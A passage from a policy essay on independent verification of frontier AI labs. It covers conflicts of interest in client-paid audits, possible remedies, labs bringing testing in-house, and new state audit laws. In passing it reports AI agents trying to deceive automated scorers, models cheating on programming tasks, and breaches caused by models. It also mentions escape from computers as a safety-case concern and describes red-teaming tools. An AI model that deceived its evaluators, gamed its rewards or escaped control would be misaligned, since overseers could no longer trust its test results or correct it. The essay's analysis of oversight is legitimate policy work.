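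Some of this was honest error, since many banks lost money on the same securities. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure also mattered. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, complex securities that often contained mortgage debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. Their ratings differed most for companies that probably brought the first agency more business.

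Competition added to the pressure. If an agency's employee doubted that a security deserved AAA, Scholl writes, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. Each rival gives the client another option, which raises *d* in the formula. A few rivals were enough, since three agencies dominated the market. Concern for their reputation did little to restrain the agencies because the penalties were years away. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $50 million loss in ten years' time is equivalent to only $19 million today. Many financial regulations also relied on ratings, so a high grade was worth paying for even if investors doubted it.

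Enron shows how consulting income can add to the problem. The American energy company went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored the wrongdoing rather than upset a valuable client. The consulting income gave Andersen more to lose, though one case can't prove that this was the reason. In the earlier example, another $3 million a year from consulting would raise the cost of honesty from $6 million to $15 million, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 30 per cent, instead of 12, for honesty to pay.

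The Andersen case is also evidence against relying on reputation to keep auditors honest. Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with revenue of about $9 billion a year, so it risked far more than Enron's fees were worth. The damage to its reputation drove clients away, and it gave up auditing public companies in 2002. One likely explanation is that the people who dealt with Enron did not bear most of the risk to the firm. Enron provided a tiny part of Andersen's worldwide income but a large part of its Houston office's business. A big consultancy that audits AI labs could have the same weakness if its AI team relied on one or two clients.

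Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for years. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and Enron as proof that auditors must be independent. But Wirecard better supports another of their points, that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, because forged documents can deceive even an auditor with no reason to be lenient.

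Brundage and colleagues conclude that an AI audit should either come with an explicit list of the kinds of deception it doesn't cover or be backed by unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong penalties for misleading the auditor. Auditors are also harder to fool when they get evidence at its source. A financial auditor can ask the bank for an account balance instead of accepting the client's copy of a statement, and an AI auditor can take training logs directly from the lab's servers instead of working from a selection the lab has prepared.

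### Licences and reputation

Several proposals for AI would combine the client-pays model with licensing. In the version Fathom promotes, the government sets safety outcomes, and licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to check whether developers meet them. Developers choose whether to take part.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2026) thinks that letting developers choose and pay their auditors would repeat the mistake made with the rating agencies. Weil, a law professor and fellow at the institute, argues that an independent verification organization (IVO) that depends on repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and that a developer who shops around will find a lenient one. The problem gets worse if a pass also protects the developer from lawsuits. The developer then has a reason to do only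 what earns the pass, and the certificate would be worth buying even if nobody believed it, as with credit ratings.

Customers may not insist on strict verification either. Scholl contrasts AI with buildings, where the buyer usually wants a strict fire code because the buyer suffers if the building burns down. Some buyers of AI might take a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features. Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a respected product-safety certifier that manufacturers pay. Weil replies that UL's model works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt. A rogue AI agent, however, could attack a company that has never dealt with the developer or its customers.

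Supporters answer that a licensed verifier has more to lose, because the government can revoke the licence of an IVO that fails to ensure the safety outcomes. In the example, an IVO with four clients, each paying $2 million a year, would lose $40 million in fees over five years if it lost its licence. Fathom also wants licensed evaluators to have safeguards for their financial independence and against conflicts of interest, and it criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire an auditor without these safeguards.

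Reputation may also give auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

A licence raises *C*, the cost of exposure, but does much less to raise *q*, the chance of exposure, because someone in government still has to notice that a report was lenient. Weil is right that the government needs some experts of its own, and that they must be able to withstand pressure from powerful companies. But Weil goes too far in arguing that if the government could reliably second-guess IVOs' technical judgements, there would be little reason to outsource the work to them. It takes fewer experts to re-check some audits than to perform them all. In Gujarat,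 the colleges repeated one reading in five.

A regulator that finds a lenient report may also hesitate to punish the auditor. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business for fear of leaving too few. A regulator with only three licensed IVOs would face the same dilemma. If it acted on only half the lenient reports that came to light, a 15 per cent chance of exposure would mean only a 7.5 per cent chance of punishment. The expected penalty would then be $3.75 million, less than the $6 million cost of reporting honestly.

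A verifier's reputation also depends on outsiders being able to judge its work. Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, complain in Fortune (2026) that outsiders cannot tell a lab with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. If they are right, outsiders will also struggle to tell a strict verifier from a lenient one.

Scholl finds another gap in Fathom's plan. The private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's version could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Fathom's IVOs cannot, so they can punish a client only by cutting off their own income. The critics are therefore right that a licence alone would not solve the problem, but licensing could still help if the government checked the audits and developers could not choose their IVO.

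### Remedies in a small market

The table shows the example with several changes, made one at a time. In the original example, honesty costs the auditor $6 million and leniency costs it $2.5 million.

| Change | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency | Which pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common fund pays a fixed fee, but the lab still chooses the auditor | $6m | $2.5m | Leniency |
| The auditor must rotate off in two years | $2.4m | $2.5m | Honesty, barely |
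| Re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 15 per cent | $6m | $7.5m | Honesty |
| An outside body chooses the auditor, and the lab cannot dismiss it | $0 | $2.5m | Honesty |

These remedies would have to work in a much smaller market than Gujarat's, which had hundreds of plants and, in the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms. Five of the companies that signed the White House accord develop frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that outside bodies had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

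Random assignment doesn't suit such a small field. If only two groups can test whether a model secretly works against its developers, drawing lots between them achieves little, and a wider draw might give the job to specialists in biology. Scholl also objects that random assignment removes verifiers' incentive to compete, and Fathom's plan relies on competition to improve the science of testing. But honesty pays in the example because the lab no longer chooses its verifier, and taking away that choice doesn't require a lottery. An outside body could choose the best-qualified group for each audit, which would leave verifiers a reason to improve. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as it would at a lab.

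That outside body could be a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would buy several audits at AAL-2. But companies could leave a voluntary fund. If five labs contributed equally, one lab unhappy with a report could withdraw a fifth of the fund's income, and the fund might choose more lenient assessors to prevent that. A compulsory levy would avoid this problem.

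**Fixed fees** work equally well in large and small markets. They prevent auditors from cutting corners to offer the lowest price, as auditors did in Gujarat, and stop clients from paying more for a favourable result. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to require payment upfront. But a fixed fee doesn't help if the auditor still fears losing the client, as the first row of the table shows.

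**Rotating auditors** limits how much future income a lab can threaten to withhold, and the next auditor may find what the last one missed. After Enron, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, testified in favour of compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress didn't adopt it. With only three qualified AI auditors, each would soon return to the same lab and would have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Every change would also require months of learning and give another firm access to the lab's secrets. Rotating individual staff within a firm is easier, but the firm still depends on the client for income.

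Another option is to limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The SEC bars rating agencies from rating clients that supply 10 per cent or more of their revenue. Bond Case Briefs (2022) reports that the SEC accused Egan-Jones, a rating agency, of breaking this rule. According to the law firm Norris McLaughlin, the agency agreed to pay a $1.7 million penalty without admitting the allegations. Under the same limit, an AI auditor that earned equal income from each client would need at least eleven clients. The rule would therefore favour large consultancies with many other customers, which are also the firms most likely to sell other services to a lab.

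A **ban on consulting** for audit clients deals with that risk, and it works no matter how few auditors there are. But labs want help from the same few experts who could audit them, such as METR and Goodfire. An expert could advise one lab and audit another, but would then have a commercial tie to the audited lab's competitor.

Smaller firms may also struggle to keep sales staff away from audit decisions. The SEC's 2014 rules require this separation at rating agencies but provide an exemption for small ones. Such rules can weaken over time. The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a newsletter article on accounting, calls another attempt to relax the rules for financial auditors "opportunistic deregulation".

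**Re-checks by a regulator** suit a small market best because they don't depend on having many auditors. One capable public body, such as AISI or CAISI, would be enough, but it would have to check more than Gujarat did. If re-checks were the only way lenient reports came to light, a body that re-checked one audit in five would have to catch three-quarters of the lenient reports it examined to reach a 15 per cent chance of exposure. With only five labs, it could re-check part of every audit, and then it would need to catch only 15 per cent of lenient reports.

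Gujarat's colleges could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment a few days later. An AI model may have changed by then, so a regulator would need to preserve the tested version and use the auditor's settings. It would also need a legal right to access the model, a right AISI did not have when it received a wrongly configured version of GPT-5.5.

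## The argument that labs will do the verifying themselves

Every remedy for the client-pays model assumes that outside verifiers will exist. A sceptic might argue that labs hire outsiders because testing is new and the public is nervous, and that as the work matures, labs will build their own teams, buy the outside firms or hire away their staff. Rules about who pays the auditor would then have little effect, because few outside auditors would be left.

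### Why a lab would rather do the work itself

Labs employ the people who trained the model, hold the unreleased versions, own the computing power and can outbid a nonprofit for staff. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to rely on OpenAI for transcripts, whereas an employee could have read the records directly.

Testing also has to keep pace with training. If a monitor shows on Monday that a model has begun to cheat on its programming tasks, an in-house team can examine the rewards that afternoon and change them on Tuesday, while an outside team might still be waiting for permission to see the logs. A late report may describe a version that no longer exists. AISI had this kind of problem with GPT-5.5 because OpenAI kept updating the model's safeguards.

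Every outsider is also one more person who could leak a design, and the best outsiders tend to work for competitors too. Employees can leak as well, but a lab can dismiss them and monitor their computers.

Finally, most businesses want a product that works, not test reports from several firms. OpenAI (2026) made this case in March when it announced that it was buying a testing company. It called evaluation, security and compliance "foundational requirements" for companies that use AI agents. Customers might well prefer to get these from the supplier, just as car buyers expect the manufacturer to test the brakes.

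These are good arguments, and Irregular's accidents make them stronger. But outsiders don't have to wait until training is over. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had promised this access but had not named a partner or set terms. The November agreements did both, though METR will study only one training run.

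Labs don't have every kind of expertise either. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), sent to the American standards agency, said that any one organisation would struggle to hire world-class experts in every subject relevant to AI safety. The company had just worked with outside biosecurity specialists to study whether GPT-4 helped people find information about creating biological threats. OpenAI has grown a lot since then, but it still uses outside specialists.

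### Make or buy

Economists call this a make-or-buy decision. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why companies exist at all if markets can supply whatever they need. His answer was that using a market has its own costs. A company has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and deal with whatever the contract failed to foresee. It will do a job itself if

*m* < *f* + *t*

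where *m* is the cost of doing the work in-house, *f* is the supplier's fee and *t* is the cost of dealing with the supplier.

Suppose a lab needs its safeguards tested year-round, and its own team would cost $3 million (all figures here are invented). An outside firm would charge $2 million, because it can share specialists and tools among several clients, but contracts, security checks and delays would cost the lab another $1.5 million. The lab would save $500,000 by doing the testing itself. But if it needs a virologist for only one month a year, it might pay an outside one $100,000 in fees and spend $50,000 on other costs. That is far less than a full-time salary, so the lab would hire from outside.

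The economist Oliver Williamson worked out that *t* is likely to be high when the parties can't predict what they will need, and when the work requires investments that are worth little outside the relationship, which he called *asset specificity*. An evaluator that spends a year learning one lab's training software has knowledge it can't easily sell elsewhere. The lab can then press it for a lower fee, and if nobody else knows the software, the evaluator can press the lab for a higher one. Buying the evaluator ends this bargaining. It makes most sense when the work is frequent, because a permanent team would otherwise have too little to do.

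On this reasoning, different kinds of testing should end up in different places.

| Work | How often | Value of the skills at other labs | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a training run for bad behaviour | Constantly | Low, because each lab has its own systems | Make |
| Testing whether a model helps with pathogens | A few times a year | High, because the same biologists can test any model | Buy |
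| Attacking the filters | At each release and update | Fairly high | Some of each |
| Studying a model's inner workings | Increasingly often | High, unless the tools fit only one lab's models | Could go either way |

The calculation assumes that a result is worth the same whoever produces it. That is roughly true when the lab wants to fix its model, but not when it wants to convince someone else.

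A hospital might think a safety claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, and be willing to buy the model only if that rises to 90. If the lab would have announced that the claim was true regardless of what its tests found, its announcement leaves the hospital's estimate at 80. A pass from the independent and capable reviewer in the earlier table raises it to 95. The lab would therefore need the outside reviewer to make the sale, even if its own testing were free. A lab with a long record of publishing bad news about itself would be more convincing, but its customers would first have to know how complete that record was.

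### Internal and external audit

The sceptic makes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that labs will do their testing in-house, and the second is that they will also do in-house the verification that customers, courts and governments rely on. A lab could do nearly all its own testing and still need an outsider to vouch for the results.

Large companies use both internal and external auditors to check their accounts. The internal auditors are employees who work there all year, know the systems and report problems to managers and a committee of the board. The external auditor gives shareholders and lenders an opinion on the accounts, and can save time by using some of the internal team's work, but remains responsible for the opinion. Superb internal auditors may make the external audit cheaper, but the company can't publish a letter from them in place of that audit.

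Outside verification can be worth having even when insiders are better at finding problems. In 2002 internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telecoms company, uncovered about $3.8 billion of running costs that the company had improperly recorded as investments. The external auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed them. WorldCom's finance chief had asked Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, to postpone her work, but she carried on. Cooper's team did better than Andersen in this case, but investors can't assume that every company has an internal auditor like her, or that management won't succeed in stopping one.

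Andersen had done internal audit work at Enron as well as the external audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars the external auditor of a public company from also doing its internal audit. The ban applies even where it would be cheaper to have one firm do both.

The White House accord also calls for both internal and external checks, so six AI companies have accepted, at least on paper, that internal checks do not replace external ones.

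American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, so the comparison with financial auditing doesn't show how much verification labs would buy voluntarily. Many companies hired outside auditors in the 1920s, before the law required it, because investors wanted them. But those investors stood to lose their own money if the accounts were wrong, whereas many of the people an AI system could harm buy nothing from the lab.

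### Promptfoo

The clearest case of a lab bringing testing in-house is OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced on 9 March 2026. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024 to help developers test applications that run on language models. A developer writes a file that lists prompts, the answers the application should give and the rules for scoring them. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), the software then sends the prompts to one or more models and scores the replies. It can also simulate attacks and compare a new version of an application with the old one before release.

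A bank could test its customer-service agent by trying several hundred ways to make it reveal another customer's balance. If a software update made the agent easier to fool, the bank would find out before its customers did.

Promptfoo had quickly gained a lot of users for a company with a staff of 23. Webster and D'Angelo said in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used its tool, that 130,000 were active each month and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gave much lower figures of more than 125,000 developers and 30-odd Fortune 500 companies.

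OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for Promptfoo. Estimates of Promptfoo's earlier valuation range from about $85.5 million (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security*, 2026) to about $119 million (CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*). Either amount would be a small purchase for a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI said it would put the technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents, so that automated attacks and security tests come with the product. Three months later it announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing service, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement (OpenAI, 2026). From 31 October, existing users could only read their old work, and the service was due to shut down on 30 November. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warned that the change carried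 a risk, because a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed if the release software still shows a green light. OpenAI also told users to check any scoring rules they recreated, since the two systems may not give identical results.

According to its project page, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, but its original tool is still open source under the MIT licence, so anyone can copy and change it. If OpenAI made the tests more lenient towards its own models, outsiders could spot the change in the code and maintain a separate version. They would have to find other people to maintain it, though, because the team that knew the software best now works for OpenAI.

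Promptfoo's work on rival models is harder to trace. Developers used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's and Google's, and the founders promised to keep supporting many providers. In April 2026 the menu on Promptfoo's *Authors* page still listed "Foundation Model Reports", but that is weak evidence that anyone was still writing them. Even a fair comparison would now be awkward to publish, because readers would suspect bias if it favoured OpenAI, and somebody at OpenAI would have to approve of helping a competitor if it favoured Anthropic.

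The purchase of Promptfoo supports the claim about testing. It is weaker evidence about verification, because Promptfoo mostly helped businesses test their own applications and did not vouch for OpenAI's claims to the public. However, OpenAI also promised that Frontier would produce records to help customers "meet growing governance, risk, and compliance expectations for AI". A bank could then use OpenAI's software to produce a report for its regulator about an agent that runs on OpenAI's model. If the regulator accepts that report as sufficient, OpenAI will have moved from testing into verification.

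### Automated testing and safety cases

Automation should help labs do more of the verification themselves. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with a second and tries to provoke bad behaviour, while a third scores the result. Work that once took a researcher days can run overnight. The main cost is then computing power, which labs get more cheaply than their customers do.

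Outsiders can automate their analysis too, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. But Mother Jones quotes one of those investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A lab's own staff will have the same trouble with their agents. The staff may notice more of the mistakes, because they know what the records should look like, but they also have a deadline to meet. And running more automated tests helps little if the model under test has learned to deceive automated scorers, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July.

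Labs are also writing their own **safety cases**. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a training run, a lab might argue that the model can't escape its computers, and support that with claims about the network, the monitoring and the model's abilities, each with test results. OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as "complementing our safety cases" in the passage of its announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. By that description, OpenAI makes the main argument and the outsiders add to it.

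Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. In Britain, the operator of an oil platform writes its own safety case, which is sensible because it knows the platform best. But a regulator has to accept the case before the platform can operate. When an AI lab writes a safety case, no regulator at present decides whether to accept it. Apollo's four claims about subversion would fit into a safety case, so its reports may show how well outsiders can check one.

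### The Frontier Model Forum's account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, set out its position a year before the accord. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks the lab's own work. An assessor might rerun the tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or look for gaps between the results and the conclusion.
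- **Robustness** work applies different methods to the same question, such as an attack the lab hadn't thought of.
- **Supplementation** provides skills or extra hands that the lab lacks.

The Forum expects outsiders to be most useful when a model is close to a dangerous level of ability, when its safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. It suggests that a limited confirmation may be enough for models far from that level. It says outside assessments complement rather than replace a lab's internal processes.

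Hiring outsiders to supplement a lab's own testing is an ordinary make-or-buy decision. The Forum says it saves labs from keeping "large standing teams" for every possible risk, but a lab that tests for biological weapons risks every week might decide to keep such a team. Labs could also do robustness work themselves, which the Forum accepts if the internal assessors are "sufficiently independent" of the people who ran the original tests. A separate internal team would probably catch many of its colleagues' mistakes, but a sceptical customer would learn less from its approval than from an outside firm's, because the team works for the lab.

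Confirmation is the hardest of these for a lab to do itself. The Forum considers it useful because replication often exposes errors in how the lab ran a test, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. A second in-house team could find some of these problems, but only an outside check gives the public reason to think that nobody hid them.

The Forum's members would all be subject to whatever became normal practice, and its account leaves them in charge. Developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply they can look, and assessors get only the information they need. The account doesn't cover auditing or checks on legal compliance, so it can't settle whether labs should face either. But the Forum does concede that outside assessment won't reach the depth and scale required without a clear economic model, which would matter little to labs that wanted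 to do everything themselves.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also credits outsiders with validating safety claims and protecting against blind spots. A year later, Sam Altman told a conference that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to Boise State Public Radio. He spoke on the day OpenAI announced its assessors, while the company was under pressure over Hugging Face, so his remark was predictable and is weaker evidence than the contracts.

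### Goodfire

Goodfire works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. One leading lab has invested in the company, and another has been its client and wanted to buy it.

Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei said the investment reflected Anthropic's belief that this kind of research was among the best ways to turn opaque models into ones that people can understand and steer. Anthropic contributed $1 million of the total, its first direct investment in another start-up, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, citing The Information. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*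 (2026). SVDaily's report of that round does not name Anthropic among the investors.

That summer OpenAI was investigating why its models had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. According to IT之家's summary of the report, a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies never agreed on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. These details come from unnamed people, and OpenAI's announcement of its work with Goodfire does not mention them.

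The reported offer supports the sceptic. OpenAI urgently needed the skill, expected to keep needing it and was apparently willing to pay a lot to own it, much as Williamson would predict.

Goodfire's reported reason for refusing also makes economic sense. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of five labs would bring Goodfire $1.5 billion of profit over the years. Goodfire would be worth $7.5 billion as an independent company. If OpenAI bought it, the other four labs would probably leave, since none would let a competitor's subsidiary watch its training runs. OpenAI would then have to gain at least $3.5 billion from having the technology to itself to justify paying $5 billion, and Goodfire would still be right to refuse that price. If only two labs ever signed up, Goodfire would be worth $3 billion and should have accepted the $5 billion.

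The same reasoning applies to any verifier that can serve several labs, but it protects only the verifier's commercial independence. Goodfire wanted to be free to sell to everyone, which is different from being free to publish criticism of its clients. Mowshowitz suggests that readers draw their own conclusions about Goodfire's motives.

Goodfire's current work fits that reading. Its researchers work inside OpenAI and use its platform to look for known risks and odd behaviour during training that ordinary monitoring might miss. Mother Jones judged Goodfire's terms to be the vaguest among the four assessors. So although OpenAI failed to buy the company, it got much of what it wanted by contract. Goodfire remains independent, but its work there is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the public sees only what Goodfire later publishes.

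The episode also suggests how the sceptic could still be right about verification. A lab can't produce an independent opinion itself, but it can buy the few firms or hire the few people able to give one. Nonprofits such as METR have no shares to sell, but their staff can still leave to join a lab. If enough of them did, customers might have no assurance except the lab's own.

### Whose word will people accept?

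Labs will probably do most testing themselves, because the work is becoming constant, secret and specific to each lab. Whether they also take over verification depends more on whom they need to convince than on how skilled they are.

Buyers can create demand for outside verification without any law. Large companies routinely ask suppliers of online software for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls. Suppliers pay for these reports because they lose sales without them. AI buyers, at least hospitals and banks, may come to want something similar. A shop that wants help with product descriptions will rightly take the lab's word. The market on its own will therefore favour checks on harms to customers and may neglect harms to everybody else.

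Courts may get an early chance to consider a lab's own account of its safety. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If OpenAI defends itself with its own test results, the state can demand the documents behind them and bring experts to dispute the results. Every lab would have a reason to hire outsiders before the next lawsuit if the judge gave little weight to internal tests, and a reason not to if the judge treated a well-kept internal safety case as proof of reasonable care. But a court usually examines the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

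Regulators sometimes accept a company's own verification, so the sceptic's claim has some basis. The American aviation regulator has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, since it lacks the staff to check everything. Boeing employees did some of this work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee later found that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 but kept the system, because Boeing still had the expertise.

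A government short of AI experts could easily make the same choice without passing a law. The signatories of the accord are supposed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. If the White House accepts any firm a company names, even one that the company can dismiss and whose evidence it can redact, a lab will get most of the advantages of vouching for itself without having to buy anyone.

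## Laws that require or reward independent verification

The White House accord lets each lab pick an undemanding auditor. Legislatures can create demand for better auditors in three ways. They can impose a *mandate*, which requires labs to undergo an audit and penalises those that refuse. They can offer a *legal benefit*, such as protection in court, to labs that choose to be audited. They can also impose *liability* for harm a lab causes through carelessness, which gives the lab a reason to gather evidence of its care before anyone sues.

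These routes make labs want different things from an audit. Suppose an audit costs $1 million (all figures here are invented). A lab under a mandate wants an audit that satisfies the regulator, and a cheap one does that as well as a good one unless the regulator can tell them apart. Now suppose there is no mandate, but the lab has a 10 per cent chance of facing a $500 million lawsuit, which it would lose half the time. If an audit counts only as some evidence of care, and cuts the chance of losing from 50 to 45 per cent, it reduces the lab's expected loss by $2.5 million. If the law presumes that an audited lab was careful, and the chance of losing falls to 20 per cent, the reduction is $15 million.

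A stronger benefit will therefore persuade more labs to get audited, but as Weil warned, it also gives them more reason to look for a lenient auditor. Under ordinary liability, a judge or jury decides how much weight to give an audit, so a thorough audit should help a lab more than a superficial one if the court can tell them apart.

### Regulatory markets and private governance

The idea of licensing private verifiers for AI goes back to Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments lacked the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and would be too slow to update them. Under their plan, a government would set only the desired outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving it, and the government would license those with convincing methods. Every AI company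 would have to hire a licensed regulator of its choice. A regulator whose clients kept missing the target would lose its licence.

The plan suits harms that are frequent enough to measure. For example, a government could learn within a year or two whether cars overseen by one regulator crash more than cars overseen by another. But like reputation, the plan is a weak check where disasters are rare.

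*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, would make certification voluntary. Labs could seek it from a private body that the government authorises and oversees, and certified labs would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified model to write fraudulent emails, the victims could still sue the criminal but would find it much harder to sue the lab. Labs might well volunteer on these terms. But certification would replace some of the pressure from liability, so the public would be worse off if certificates were easy to get.

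Fathom's version offers a smaller reward. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the group as the source of California's SB 813. The bill's history, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), shows that an early version of the bill would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person could still have won by proving that the developer had been careless.

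Connecticut is trying the model on a small scale, with a pilot of up to five IVOs.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), though some accounts treat it as a bill that failed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms the signature. Before Newsom signed the bill, legislators had removed most of the incentives for labs to use it.

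The final law does not require developers to hire an IVO, and it drops the presumption of reasonable care. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the scheme's standards is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway, so the clause does little more than confirm that it may.

By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The company an IVO assesses may pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. That phrase omits financial dependence, although another clause covers whether financial relationships affect the IVO's judgement. An IVO with a single client might therefore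 qualify unless the agency sets stricter criteria.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. It does not have to report what it found at any lab, so a Californian could read these reports and learn nothing about the systems the IVO verified.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It regulates auditors but does not create demand for their services. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without joining a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Most of the voluntary work that METR or Apollo Research does for labs would probably fall outside that definition.

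The conduct rules are still worth having, because they deal with the career ties that most other schemes neglect:

- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit. A METR evaluator reportedly did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026.
- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a position with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
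- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.

An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not, so an auditor could apply for a job there immediately after finishing the audit. Licensed accountants count as meeting most of the register's rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so accounting firms avoid some paperwork that a specialist nonprofit would face.

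Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, which has no duty to publish it. The report must list any important evidence or systems that the auditor could not see. That list helps an honest company, but a company with something to hide can withhold the report. Neither law gives auditors a right to see a company's evidence or systems.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Each must have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and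 New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover subjects including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks of models that the developer uses only internally.

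If a lab's framework promises a test for biological-weapons risk before every release, an auditor who finds that the lab skipped one can report a breach. It is less clear what the auditor could do if the framework promised only weak tests and the lab ran them all. The accord has much the same weakness.

Illinois keeps the client-pays model, in which each developer hires its own auditor. The law requires auditors to be competent and to screen for conflicts of interest. It also bars them from having a financial interest in the developer, though an ordinary fee apparently doesn't count as one. The auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance "or lack thereof", according to DLA Piper (2026).

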